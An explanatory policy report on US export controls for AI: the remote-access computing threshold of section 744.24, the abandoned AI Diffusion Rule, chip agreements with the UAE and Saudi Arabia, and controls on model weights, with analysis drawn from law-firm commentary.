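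Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries whose companies the rule covers, though the main target is China. BIS counts only the computing power that restricted companies can use, so a very large data centre with one small Chinese tenant stays below the threshold.

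It is less clear how to count several small tenants. WilmerHale describes the total as the access restricted companies receive, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the access one such company receives. If five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s in the same building, each has about 3.2 million TPP, but together they have about 15.8 million, which is over the threshold.

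BIS counts the chips in "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Linked data centers are sites connected by a network so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and use them to run many separate experiments or serve a finished model to users. To train one large model on all the chips, it would have to connect the sites, which might make them linked.

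BIS also wanted to prevent Chinese companies from renting through someone else, so Section 744.24 covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. If a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai, the firm's capacity counts. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day interprets the rule as covering remote access used to supply models to restricted companies as well as to train them. On that interpretation, the rule could also cover a firm that only runs an existing model for Chinese clients.

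The requirement continues after delivery, so an operator needs a licence if it starts giving Chinese customers more than 12,000,000 TPP on chips it already has. BIS treats this change as a "transfer (in-country)", one of the events that can require a licence under the EAR. The company that has the chips is responsible for getting the licence, even if it played no part in importing them, and WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), suppliers that ship without a licence generally have to tell the recipient about the condition. Putting an American chip in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the requirement, because BIS has ruled out the de minimis exemption for these transactions.

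No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case. For the newest chips, this policy is milder than the one for sales. A B200 exceeds the limits that BIS set in January 2026, so an application to ship one to China still faces a presumption of denial, while an application to let a Chinese company use B200s in Thailand does not. The difference has some logic, since remote access is easier to withdraw than a chip that has been shipped.

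### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The threshold corresponds to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), a small cluster by current standards. TechCrunch estimated about 750, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In practice a training run achieves only part of this, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The total is therefore

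758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The cluster would need a little over two years to perform that many. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released in early 2025, is 4.6 × 10²⁶, which would take the cluster nearly 49 years. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold at one data centre therefore can't train a model there on the scale of recent American ones.

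A cluster of 758 H100s could still train a capable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic performance as H100s. At the same efficiency, the cluster could repeat that run in about five months. V3 was among the strongest open-weight models when it came out. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final run, and a developer aiming for the frontier in late 2026 would need far more computing power. Even so, V3 shows that the number of operations alone is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The cluster could also adapt an existing model to a new task, which usually takes much less computing power than training one from scratch.

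The threshold is low compared with earlier American limits. According to WilmerHale, the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies import more than twice that amount without a licence, as a small order. It would also have given each middle-tier country a quota of 790 million TPP, about 66 times the new threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The earlier limits applied to chips that would stay in the importing country, so they are a poor guide to how much remote use is dangerous, but the comparison suggests that many ordinary commercial contracts will need a licence.

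BIS says it wants to keep restricted companies from computing power on a scale "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, and the amount depends on the number of users, so a threshold meant to cover both has to be fairly low. A low threshold is also harder to evade by splitting work among several unconnected operators. But BIS will have to examine many rentals that could not produce a frontier model. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as two key issues for companies to raise in public comments.

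Like the fixed limits on individual chips, the threshold will become stricter over time if BIS leaves it unchanged. About 330 B200s are enough to reach it, and as chips become more powerful, fewer will be needed.

### What suppliers have to find out

Like other end-use controls, section 744.24 depends on what the supplier "knows". Jones Day notes that under the EAR this includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. These checks are broader than the licence requirement. A Thai company with a minority Chinese shareholder is not restricted if its headquarters and ultimate parent are outside Macau and the D:5 countries, but the data centre still has to find out about the shareholder.

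Lawyers differ slightly on what happens when a data centre doesn't provide enough information. National Law Review describes this only as a red flag, while WilmerHale and Katten write that BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Either way, a supplier that ships without that information is taking a serious legal risk. Even honest operators may have difficulty providing it, because a cloud company often sells capacity to resellers, whose customers may be training models for someone else.

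BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is commercially important because large Chinese internet companies need a lot of computing power to run these systems. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, so a shopping app that ranks sofas would be exempt, but probably not if it also wrote their descriptions. The same chips can do either job, so how well the exemption works depends on how much the operator knows about what its customers are running.

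Operators that provided computing power above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. An operator that carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions". These could be a heavier penalty than a fine for a business that must keep buying new chips to stay competitive, and BIS can impose them without proving that the past rentals were illegal.

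### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, because BIS would now regulate both the export of chips and a service that foreign companies provide in foreign countries. It also points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new statute to regulate that service.

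In the rule, BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, and BIS sees large-scale rental as a way to get the same computing power without one. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites, including faster development of weapons of mass destruction and sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model trained on rented chips is just as useful for these purposes as one trained on chips the developer owns. This is a good argument for the control, but it doesn't establish that Congress has authorised it.

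BIS's legal position seems strongest for new shipments. Governments have long refused exports because of what the recipient intended to do with the goods, and BIS clearly has the power to control the physical chips a supplier sends. This is also compatible with the 2009 opinion, which was about what the data centre sends to its customer, not what the chip maker sends to the data centre.

The argument is harder for chips already installed. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so BIS has some basis for saying that a new Chinese tenant can cause one. But BIS had earlier advised that a customer who rents computing capacity receives no commodity. If that is right, it's odd to call the customer the end user of the chip. BIS can reply that the end use has changed even if the end user hasn't. A court would then have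 to decide whether training a model for a Chinese company is a different use from training one for a Malaysian company.

The 90-day requirement is the most doubtful part. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition in the EAR these licences would lift. If an operator imported its chips lawfully and has not changed how it uses them, there is no obvious export, reexport or transfer for BIS to license.

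BIS also claims that its older rules already covered part of the rental business. It reads them as requiring a licence if a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing power. This test depends on the customer's share of the data centre, while the new threshold depends on the amount of computing power it uses. If a Chinese customer uses 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, it has about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but on BIS's reading the supplier already needed a licence. A customer that uses 6,000 of 20,000 H100s has about 95 million TPP and falls under the new rule, but not under the older one as BIS reads it.

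BIS wants companies that broke the older requirement to report themselves, but a supplier that discloses an old contract may be admitting to a violation that did not exist when it signed. The law firms that have commented are sceptical of BIS's position. National Law Review treats it as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". The Legal 500 article that describes the 2009 opinion concludes that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to restricted countries. These firms advise companies that would benefit from the narrower reading, but they are right that BIS's published advice before 2026 gave little warning of the wider one.

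The lobbying for the Remote Access Security Act is weaker evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access than it may seem, because an agency can ask for clearer powers when it already has some. The bill would also do more than the existing rule. Section 744.24 depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The bill could cover that company because it applies to foreign persons' remote access to controlled items.

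Courts may not settle any of this soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so an operator would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. Operators also depend on BIS for future licences, so they have a reason to negotiate before suing.

### Reactions up to December 2026

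In the first weeks, most of the published response came from law firms advising their clients. Katten told data centres in allied countries the "good news" that the rule does not ban US chips, and recommended that they immediately review their customers for Chinese ownership or control. Holland & Knight advised companies throughout the supply chain to prepare for enforcement inquiries. An operator with large Chinese customers can apply for a licence, reduce those customers' capacity to below the threshold, or drop them. Dropping them is the safest option legally and may appeal to operators with plenty of other demand for their chips, but a data centre built mainly to serve Chinese companies could lose most of its business.

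The governments of countries that host these data centres have their own reasons to be careful, because BIS has said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help the country show that it does not tolerate evasion. The Vanguard USA places this announcement in the week before the rule came out, so it was not a response to the published text.

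Existing operators need their licences 29 days after the comment period closes, so they will have to apply without knowing whether BIS will change the threshold.

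## Limits by country and agreements with host states

Until November 2026, a Malaysian data-centre operator with no Chinese customers could buy as many H100s as it could pay for. US controls restricted what Chinese companies could get, but did not limit how much computing power a country like Malaysia could accumulate. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the chips going to most countries and made American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule before most of its obligations began. It has since relied on licences and negotiated agreements, which depend less on how many chips a country gets than on who owns them.

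### Eighteen favoured countries and a cap for the rest

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most explicit attempt so far to decide where large AI clusters can be built. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes its purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving those who accept security conditions access to the best American models and to large clusters of chips. BIS required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement country by country.

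Eighteen places got the best terms: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these places or in the United States could receive unlimited chips there without a licence. BIS would have continued to refuse almost all licences for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. Most of the world fell in between, including Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, the Gulf states and 17 of the 27 EU members.

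Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, which all ordinary buyers in the country would have had to share. In 2024, xAI had already installed 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis. The cap would have allowed fewer of the newer chips, such as about 14,600 B300s.

The cap had exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could have its cap doubled. A company that BIS approved as a "national" validated end user could install up to roughly 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of the period, well above the cap. The cap therefore mainly limited companies that BIS had not vetted.

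American cloud companies instead faced limits on the share of their computing power they could place abroad. To build in the middle group without a licence for each shipment, a company could apply to become a "universal" validated end user. It then had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least 75% in the United States and the eighteen favoured places combined. It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them, so using the whole remaining 25% would have meant spreading it over at least four countries.

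Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its holdings, Google could have put seven percent of its chips, or 350,000 H100-equivalents, in one country, which is seven times the national cap. A country in the middle group could therefore have hosted a frontier-scale cluster much more easily if an American company owned the cluster.

### Objections and withdrawal

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia criticised it as an overreach that would weaken American companies without making anyone safer. The European Commission said the same day that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. The rule would have divided the EU's single market. Data centres in Germany would have had no cap, while all buyers in Poland would have shared a cap of 50,000 chips.

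Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would lose confidence in American supply and turn to China. China had little to sell them in the short run. In June 2025, the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. Smith's argument is more persuasive over a longer period, because a government planning ten years of investment has to consider which suppliers it will have at the end.

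Supporters thought smugglers could avoid anything less than a worldwide rule by moving to the next country. They also expected cheap energy and state money to draw the largest clusters to places such as the Gulf, where the United States would have less control over the chips and any model weights stored with them. In April 2025, Anthropic backed the rule in comments to BIS and asked BIS to lower the limit on small orders. Anthropic competes with companies that might have gained from building abroad, but its point about small orders was reasonable, because a smuggler with several front companies could have placed several orders of 1,700 chips.

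The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The agency said it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

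BIS left the text in the regulations, however. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the EAR still required a licence for the most powerful chips worldwide. BIS enforced this only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with a headquarters or parent in Macau or a D:5 country. For eighteen months, an exporter sending H100s to Paris without a licence was relying on BIS's promise not to enforce the requirement.

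The November 2026 rule ended this by removing the worldwide requirement. Holland & Knight lists other parts that BIS deleted, including the exceptions for favoured countries and small orders, the approvals for data-centre operators and the control on model weights.

### Licences for five more countries

After dropping the caps, BIS went back to its October 2023 country list. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* shows that this list included Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Vietnam, but not France or Malaysia. BIS had assembled it from country groups it already used for other controls. Exports of AI chips to the UAE, for example, needed licences because the country was in D:4, a group for countries of concern over missile technology. For listed countries not under an arms embargo, BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of approval.

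The country list was based partly on missile concerns, which made it a poor guide to where AI chips might be diverted. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Legal 500). According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Other governments may therefore get little warning before their countries are added.

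Exporters to the five countries don't need this licence if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but they do have to report the transaction. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* links to the reporting instructions and warns that they may change. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American recipients "or" end users, so it may extend to a Malaysian company that buys chips for an American tenant. An exporter would want to check this with BIS before relying on it.

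BIS can defend the distinction on security grounds, because an American cloud company is within easy reach of American courts and would risk a very large business by diverting chips. But the distinction also means that a Malaysian bank or university with no Chinese links now needs a licence for chips that Microsoft can install nearby after filing a report. The new rule is also stricter on small local buyers than the AI Diffusion Rule it replaced, which would have exempted small orders.

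The limits are much looser for American companies. They no longer have to keep half of their computing power in the United States, and a company can put 20% of it in Malaysia. Section 744.24 separately covers access by Chinese customers, wherever the data centre is.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

The UAE and Saudi Arabia needed American licences when President Trump visited them in May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, that would power about 2.5 million of Nvidia's best chips at the time. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, would build the campus, and American companies would operate its data centres.

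Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. One year's deliveries would have been ten times the number of chips the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed ordinary buyers over three years, and the chips would have been more powerful.

In return, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to protect the technology from diversion. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This resembles the 50% rule for cloud companies, since each unit of capacity in Abu Dhabi should come with at least one in America. But it is a weaker constraint, because Emirati funds could keep the promise by financing American data centres that other investors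 would have paid for anyway.

The first licences took months. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved chip sales for American companies' projects in the UAE, but none yet for G42. Microsoft said soon afterwards that its licences, old and new, covered the equivalent of 81,900 Nvidia A100 chips. That is about 26,000 H100s, measured by total processing performance (TPP). Microsoft had experience with similar terms from its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, when the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 had by then agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

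In November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The Commerce Department then authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. Counting each GB300 as one B300 processor, each authorisation covered up to about 1.9 billion TPP, 2.4 times the cap that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country.

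The licensed amounts show only what each company was allowed to buy, and no official count of the chips installed in either country appears to be public. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is a 1-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In 2025 the companies planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026, enough for around 100,000 chips.

### How the UAE's terms became a regulation

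In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of its country groups for missile and chemical or biological weapons concerns and into group A:5, which it mostly reserves for close allies. It cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, including the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) likewise attributes the decision to decades of dependable cooperation.

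Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted the recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

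The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. Anthropic and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave are not on it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, isn't on it either, but BIS intends to review licence applications involving MGX favourably. Other companies can ask to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* notes that BIS has not defined how this process works, so the benefit to private Emirati companies may be small for now.

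G42 and Core42 can stay on the list after April 2027 if they "become U.S. companies" by then. Otherwise they must apply like anyone else. BIS does not explain the phrase in its preamble. If it means moving the headquarters or the ultimate parent to the United States, the UAE would keep the data centres while its leading AI company came more fully under American law. The terms published in 2025 contained no such condition on ownership.

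Law firms disagree about what changed for the UAE, and when. Holland & Knight says the November rule imposes a "new" licence requirement there, while Legal 500 says it preserves the favourable treatment of July. The July rule shows that the requirement already existed. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* offers a likely explanation. In July, BIS wrote the UAE's terms into the regulation only for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. For 3A090.a, which covers the H100 and everything faster, it relied on the old worldwide requirement and explained in the preamble how it would enforce that requirement. When BIS abolished the worldwide requirement in November, it had to write a separate one for the UAE. A company in Dubai that needed a licence in October still needed one in December, but the November rule does give unlisted recipients a presumption of approval.

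Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* also lists the two Emirati companies among those that can use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for military and other sensitive goods, but the table in the rule authorises them only for advanced computing items. The article adds that the access is subject to the UAE's renewed commitment to matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

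That commitment is not among the conditions in the amended regulations, so if the money arrives late, G42 keeps its exemption until BIS changes the list or the exemption expires. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, call the July change a significant relaxation and say it is unclear what the United States got in return. The expiry date gives Washington some leverage over G42, but there is no expiry date for the eight American companies, which are likely to own most of the chips.

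Saudi Arabia has no comparable list. Humain needs a licence for its chips. An American company building there also needs one, because the exemption for American owners covers only the five countries BIS added in November.

### Selling the whole system

The Gulf states could offer large investments in return for access. Most countries can't, and the American AI Exports Program may suit some of them better. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the program. Groups of companies propose a package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications for a particular country or region. They must state who would build, own and operate the data centres. If the government selects a package, federal bodies such as the Export-Import Bank can support it with loans and guarantees.

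The American government helps to finance the sale, so money flows in the opposite direction from the Gulf agreements. The order does not exempt anyone from export controls, so a package with H100s for an Indonesian owner still needs a licence under the November rule. An American owner would not need that licence, which gives the companies a reason to propose American ownership.

The programme could be a quick way for a country to get good AI services, if that is mainly what it wants. A country that hopes to develop its own models has more reason to hesitate, because the US government designed the programme to spread American models along with American chips. Much would depend on whether the contract reserved some computing power for local developers.

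### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The UAE has accepted limits in return for American technology before. Under US law, American companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. Both processes can produce material for nuclear weapons, and a country can run reactors without either if others sell it fuel. The UAE now has four working reactors at Barakah, which a South Korean company built.

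Under a comparable AI agreement, the recipient would give up one especially dangerous activity, such as training models above a certain size, in exchange for reliable access to the technology for other uses. The published terms of the 2025 agreement with the UAE cover who owns and operates the chips and how to keep them from third parties, but they don't limit the size of the models G42 may train on the chips it lawfully has. The UAE would probably resist such a limit, since a government research institute in Abu Dhabi already develops its own family of models, Falcon.

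Such a promise would also be harder to check than one about uranium enrichment, because a data centre can use the same chips to train a model one month and serve it to customers the next. An enrichment plant is a separate facility built for one purpose, and inspectors know what to look for.

The nuclear agreement is also more durable. It is binding under international law, and the president had to submit it to Congress. BIS set out the UAE's access to chips in a supplement to its regulations, which it can amend without notice or public comment. A later administration can therefore easily withdraw the access or drop the conditions attached to it, which makes the arrangement less dependable for both the UAE and the United States.

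It would be useful to copy the clause in the 2009 agreement that lets the UAE ask for new terms if the United States makes a more generous nuclear agreement with another country in the Middle East. The clause reassured the UAE that it would not be worse off for agreeing first, and gave Washington a reason to hold the UAE's neighbours to the same standard. Saudi Arabia has nevertheless resisted giving up enrichment for years. In AI, the Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain the same quantity of chips in November 2025, but eight months later the UAE had much better terms.

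### One cluster in three countries

Suppose a company wants to build a cluster of 100,000 H100s, totaling about 1.58 billion TPP, twice the old national cap. The cluster could be in France, the UAE or Malaysia, and its owner could be American or local. In each case the owner uses the chips itself and has no Chinese customers.

| Location and owner | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rule of November 2026 |
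|---|---|---|
| France, US owner | No licence or cap | No licence |
| France, French owner | No licence or cap | No licence |
| UAE, US owner | Approval as a validated end user, with the 7% limit if "universal" | No licence for the eight listed companies; otherwise a licence, with a presumption of approval |
| UAE, local owner | "National" approval, or the country's whole doubled cap | No licence for G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027; otherwise a licence, with a presumption of approval |
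| Malaysia, US owner | As in the UAE | No licence, but a report |
| Malaysia, local owner | As in the UAE | Licence |

Both rules are simple to apply to France. The only complication in 2025 would have been for an American company with universal approval, which had to keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the number of chips an American company could place in the UAE or Malaysia would have depended on its total computing power. Universal approval would have let it place no more than 7% of that power in either country, so a company would have needed at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents worldwide to place 100,000 H100s in one of them. Google would have qualified easily. A company with 500,000 could have placed only 35,000 in either country, and would probably have had to seek national approval there instead.

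A local owner without national approval could not have built the cluster under the ordinary cap. If its government had signed an agreement with Washington, the cap would have doubled to almost exactly 100,000 H100s, and the cluster would have used up the country's allowance until 2028. With national approval, the owner could have built the cluster and later expanded it to about three times the size, provided the owner met BIS's security standards.

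The November rule removes these calculations and treats the two countries differently. In the UAE, Microsoft and G42 can build the cluster without a licence, although G42 should take delivery before April 2027 or secure its place on the list. A private Emirati company outside the list needs a licence and can expect to get one. The same is true of CoreWeave in Abu Dhabi, but in Malaysia it only has to make sure its supplier files a report.

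The Malaysian owner has the least certainty. If BIS treats its application the way it has treated most applications since 2023 for countries without an arms embargo, the company can expect approval. But BIS put Malaysia on the list because it suspects diversion there, and an order for 100,000 chips will attract attention. The company could reduce the risk by selling the site to an American cloud provider and renting the computing power back, but it could then use the cluster only as long as the provider and the US government allowed it.

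In all six cases, the need for a licence can depend on who the customers are. Chinese companies could use up to 12 million TPP of the cluster, less than 1% of its capacity, before section 744.24 required a licence. If Oracle built the cluster in Abu Dhabi and rented most of it to an unlisted Emirati company, BIS might treat that company as the "primary" remote end user and decide that the shipment had needed a licence.

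## Controls on model weights and on access to running models

Chip controls influence where a developer can train a model, but the finished model can be sent to places where the chips can't. In January 2025 the United States issued an export control on the weights of the largest closed models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a private letter to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, although almost none of those users would have held the weights. BIS deleted the control on weights in November 2026.

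### Three ways to supply a model

Suppose a developer in California sends a model's weights to a customer in Brazil. The customer can then run the model on any suitable chips, train it further and remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what the customer does with the model and has no technical means of stopping it.

The developer could instead install the weights in a data centre in São Paulo and let Brazilian customers use the model there. Customers would receive only the model's answers, and the developer could still cut off their access. But the weights would now be in Brazil, where a thief, a dishonest employee or the local authorities could try to copy them. Encryption reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a chip normally has to work with decrypted weights.

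The third option is to keep the model in California and answer the customer's queries over the internet. The developer can then filter requests, keep records and close the account. The customer can still copy some of the model's abilities by "distillation", collecting very many of its answers and training another model on them. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models. A distilled model is only an imitation, and training one requires chips, but the original developer can't withdraw it.

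Export law fits the first two options much better than the third. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest case for a control because they are the technology itself. A developer that sends them to São Paulo exports them even if its own subsidiary runs the data centre. Ordinary users of a model hosted in California never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not affect them, though it could apply to foreign employees who handle the file.

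### Entry 4E091

BIS created entry 4E091 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that threshold takes about 32,500 H100s running for ninety days, if each chip achieves 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Mondaq reports that in January 2025 BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released a few weeks later, was trained with more than four times the threshold amount.

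Sending such weights to any other country would have required a licence, and BIS would normally have refused one for destinations outside the eighteen favoured places. Companies from those places could have used a licence exception instead. The exception would also have let them store the weights in a third country under certain conditions, unless that country was Macau or under an arms embargo.

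The entry also covered weights that had never been in the United States. A new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), brought a model under the EAR if its developer had trained, fine-tuned or otherwise modified it on chips subject to US export controls. A French company that trained a model above the threshold in France on Nvidia chips could have shared the weights with a German partner under the licence exception. To share them with a Polish partner, it would have needed a US licence, with a presumption of denial, although France and Poland are both in the EU and NATO. If a group of countries had paid for a frontier model together, some of them could therefore have been barred from receiving its weights.

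The French company did have another way to give the Polish partner the weights, which was to publish them for everyone, including China. Entry 4E091 did not apply to published weights. This follows a general principle of the EAR, which do not cover information that is freely available to the public. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after publication. But the exemption also meant that a developer could give away a model that it was not allowed to sell. BIS was in effect relying on leading developers to keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons, which not all of them do. (Mondaq adds that a model's licence terms could determine whether its weights counted as published, so a free download was not always enough.)

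In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but entry 4E091, the control on model weights, stayed in the regulations. The Government Accountability Office found that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS had to send to Congress, according to Pillsbury. In July 2026 National Law Review warned that BIS could revive the control on weights without a new rule or any notice. It added that BIS had confirmed its non-enforcement policy in that month's rule on the UAE but had mentioned only chips. A foreign developer with Nvidia chips therefore had no formal assurance about its own weights until November 2026, when BIS removed the entry and section 734.9(l), according to Holland & Knight.

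### How open-weight models moved the threshold

BIS also excluded closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, measuring power by training operations. 4E091 covered a closed model only if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations and no published model had used more. Each time someone published a larger model, the threshold rose for everybody. The table shows the effect on three closed models. The second is the size of Grok-3.

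| Largest published model | Closed model, 2 × 10²⁶ | Closed model, 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Closed model, 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled | Not controlled | Controlled |

The published model could come from any country. If a Chinese developer had published one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, xAI could have sent Grok-3's weights to India without a licence under this entry. BIS would have had little reason to object, since an Indian company could already have downloaded a larger model for free.

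A separate allowance covered companies that built a closed model on a published one. They could add up to 10²⁵ operations, or 10% of the training total if that was more. A company starting from a published model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations could have used another 3 × 10²⁵ on its own version and kept the result private without bringing it under the controls.

The weakness of this system is that a capable model can take relatively few operations to train, as DeepSeek's V3 shows. Assuming 40% efficiency, V3's final training run took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold, so its publication would not have moved the threshold. Conversely, as training methods improve, a new closed model could be more capable than an older, larger published one and still escape control. An exporter might also have had to estimate how much computing power a Chinese competitor had used, because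 developers don't always disclose it.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two reasons for controlling a model. A government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous capability. The exclusion in 4E091 was a crude numerical version of the first approach. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second approach, because nobody can take a capability back after it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. The second approach is also easier to administer, because officials can test one model without knowing what every other model can do.

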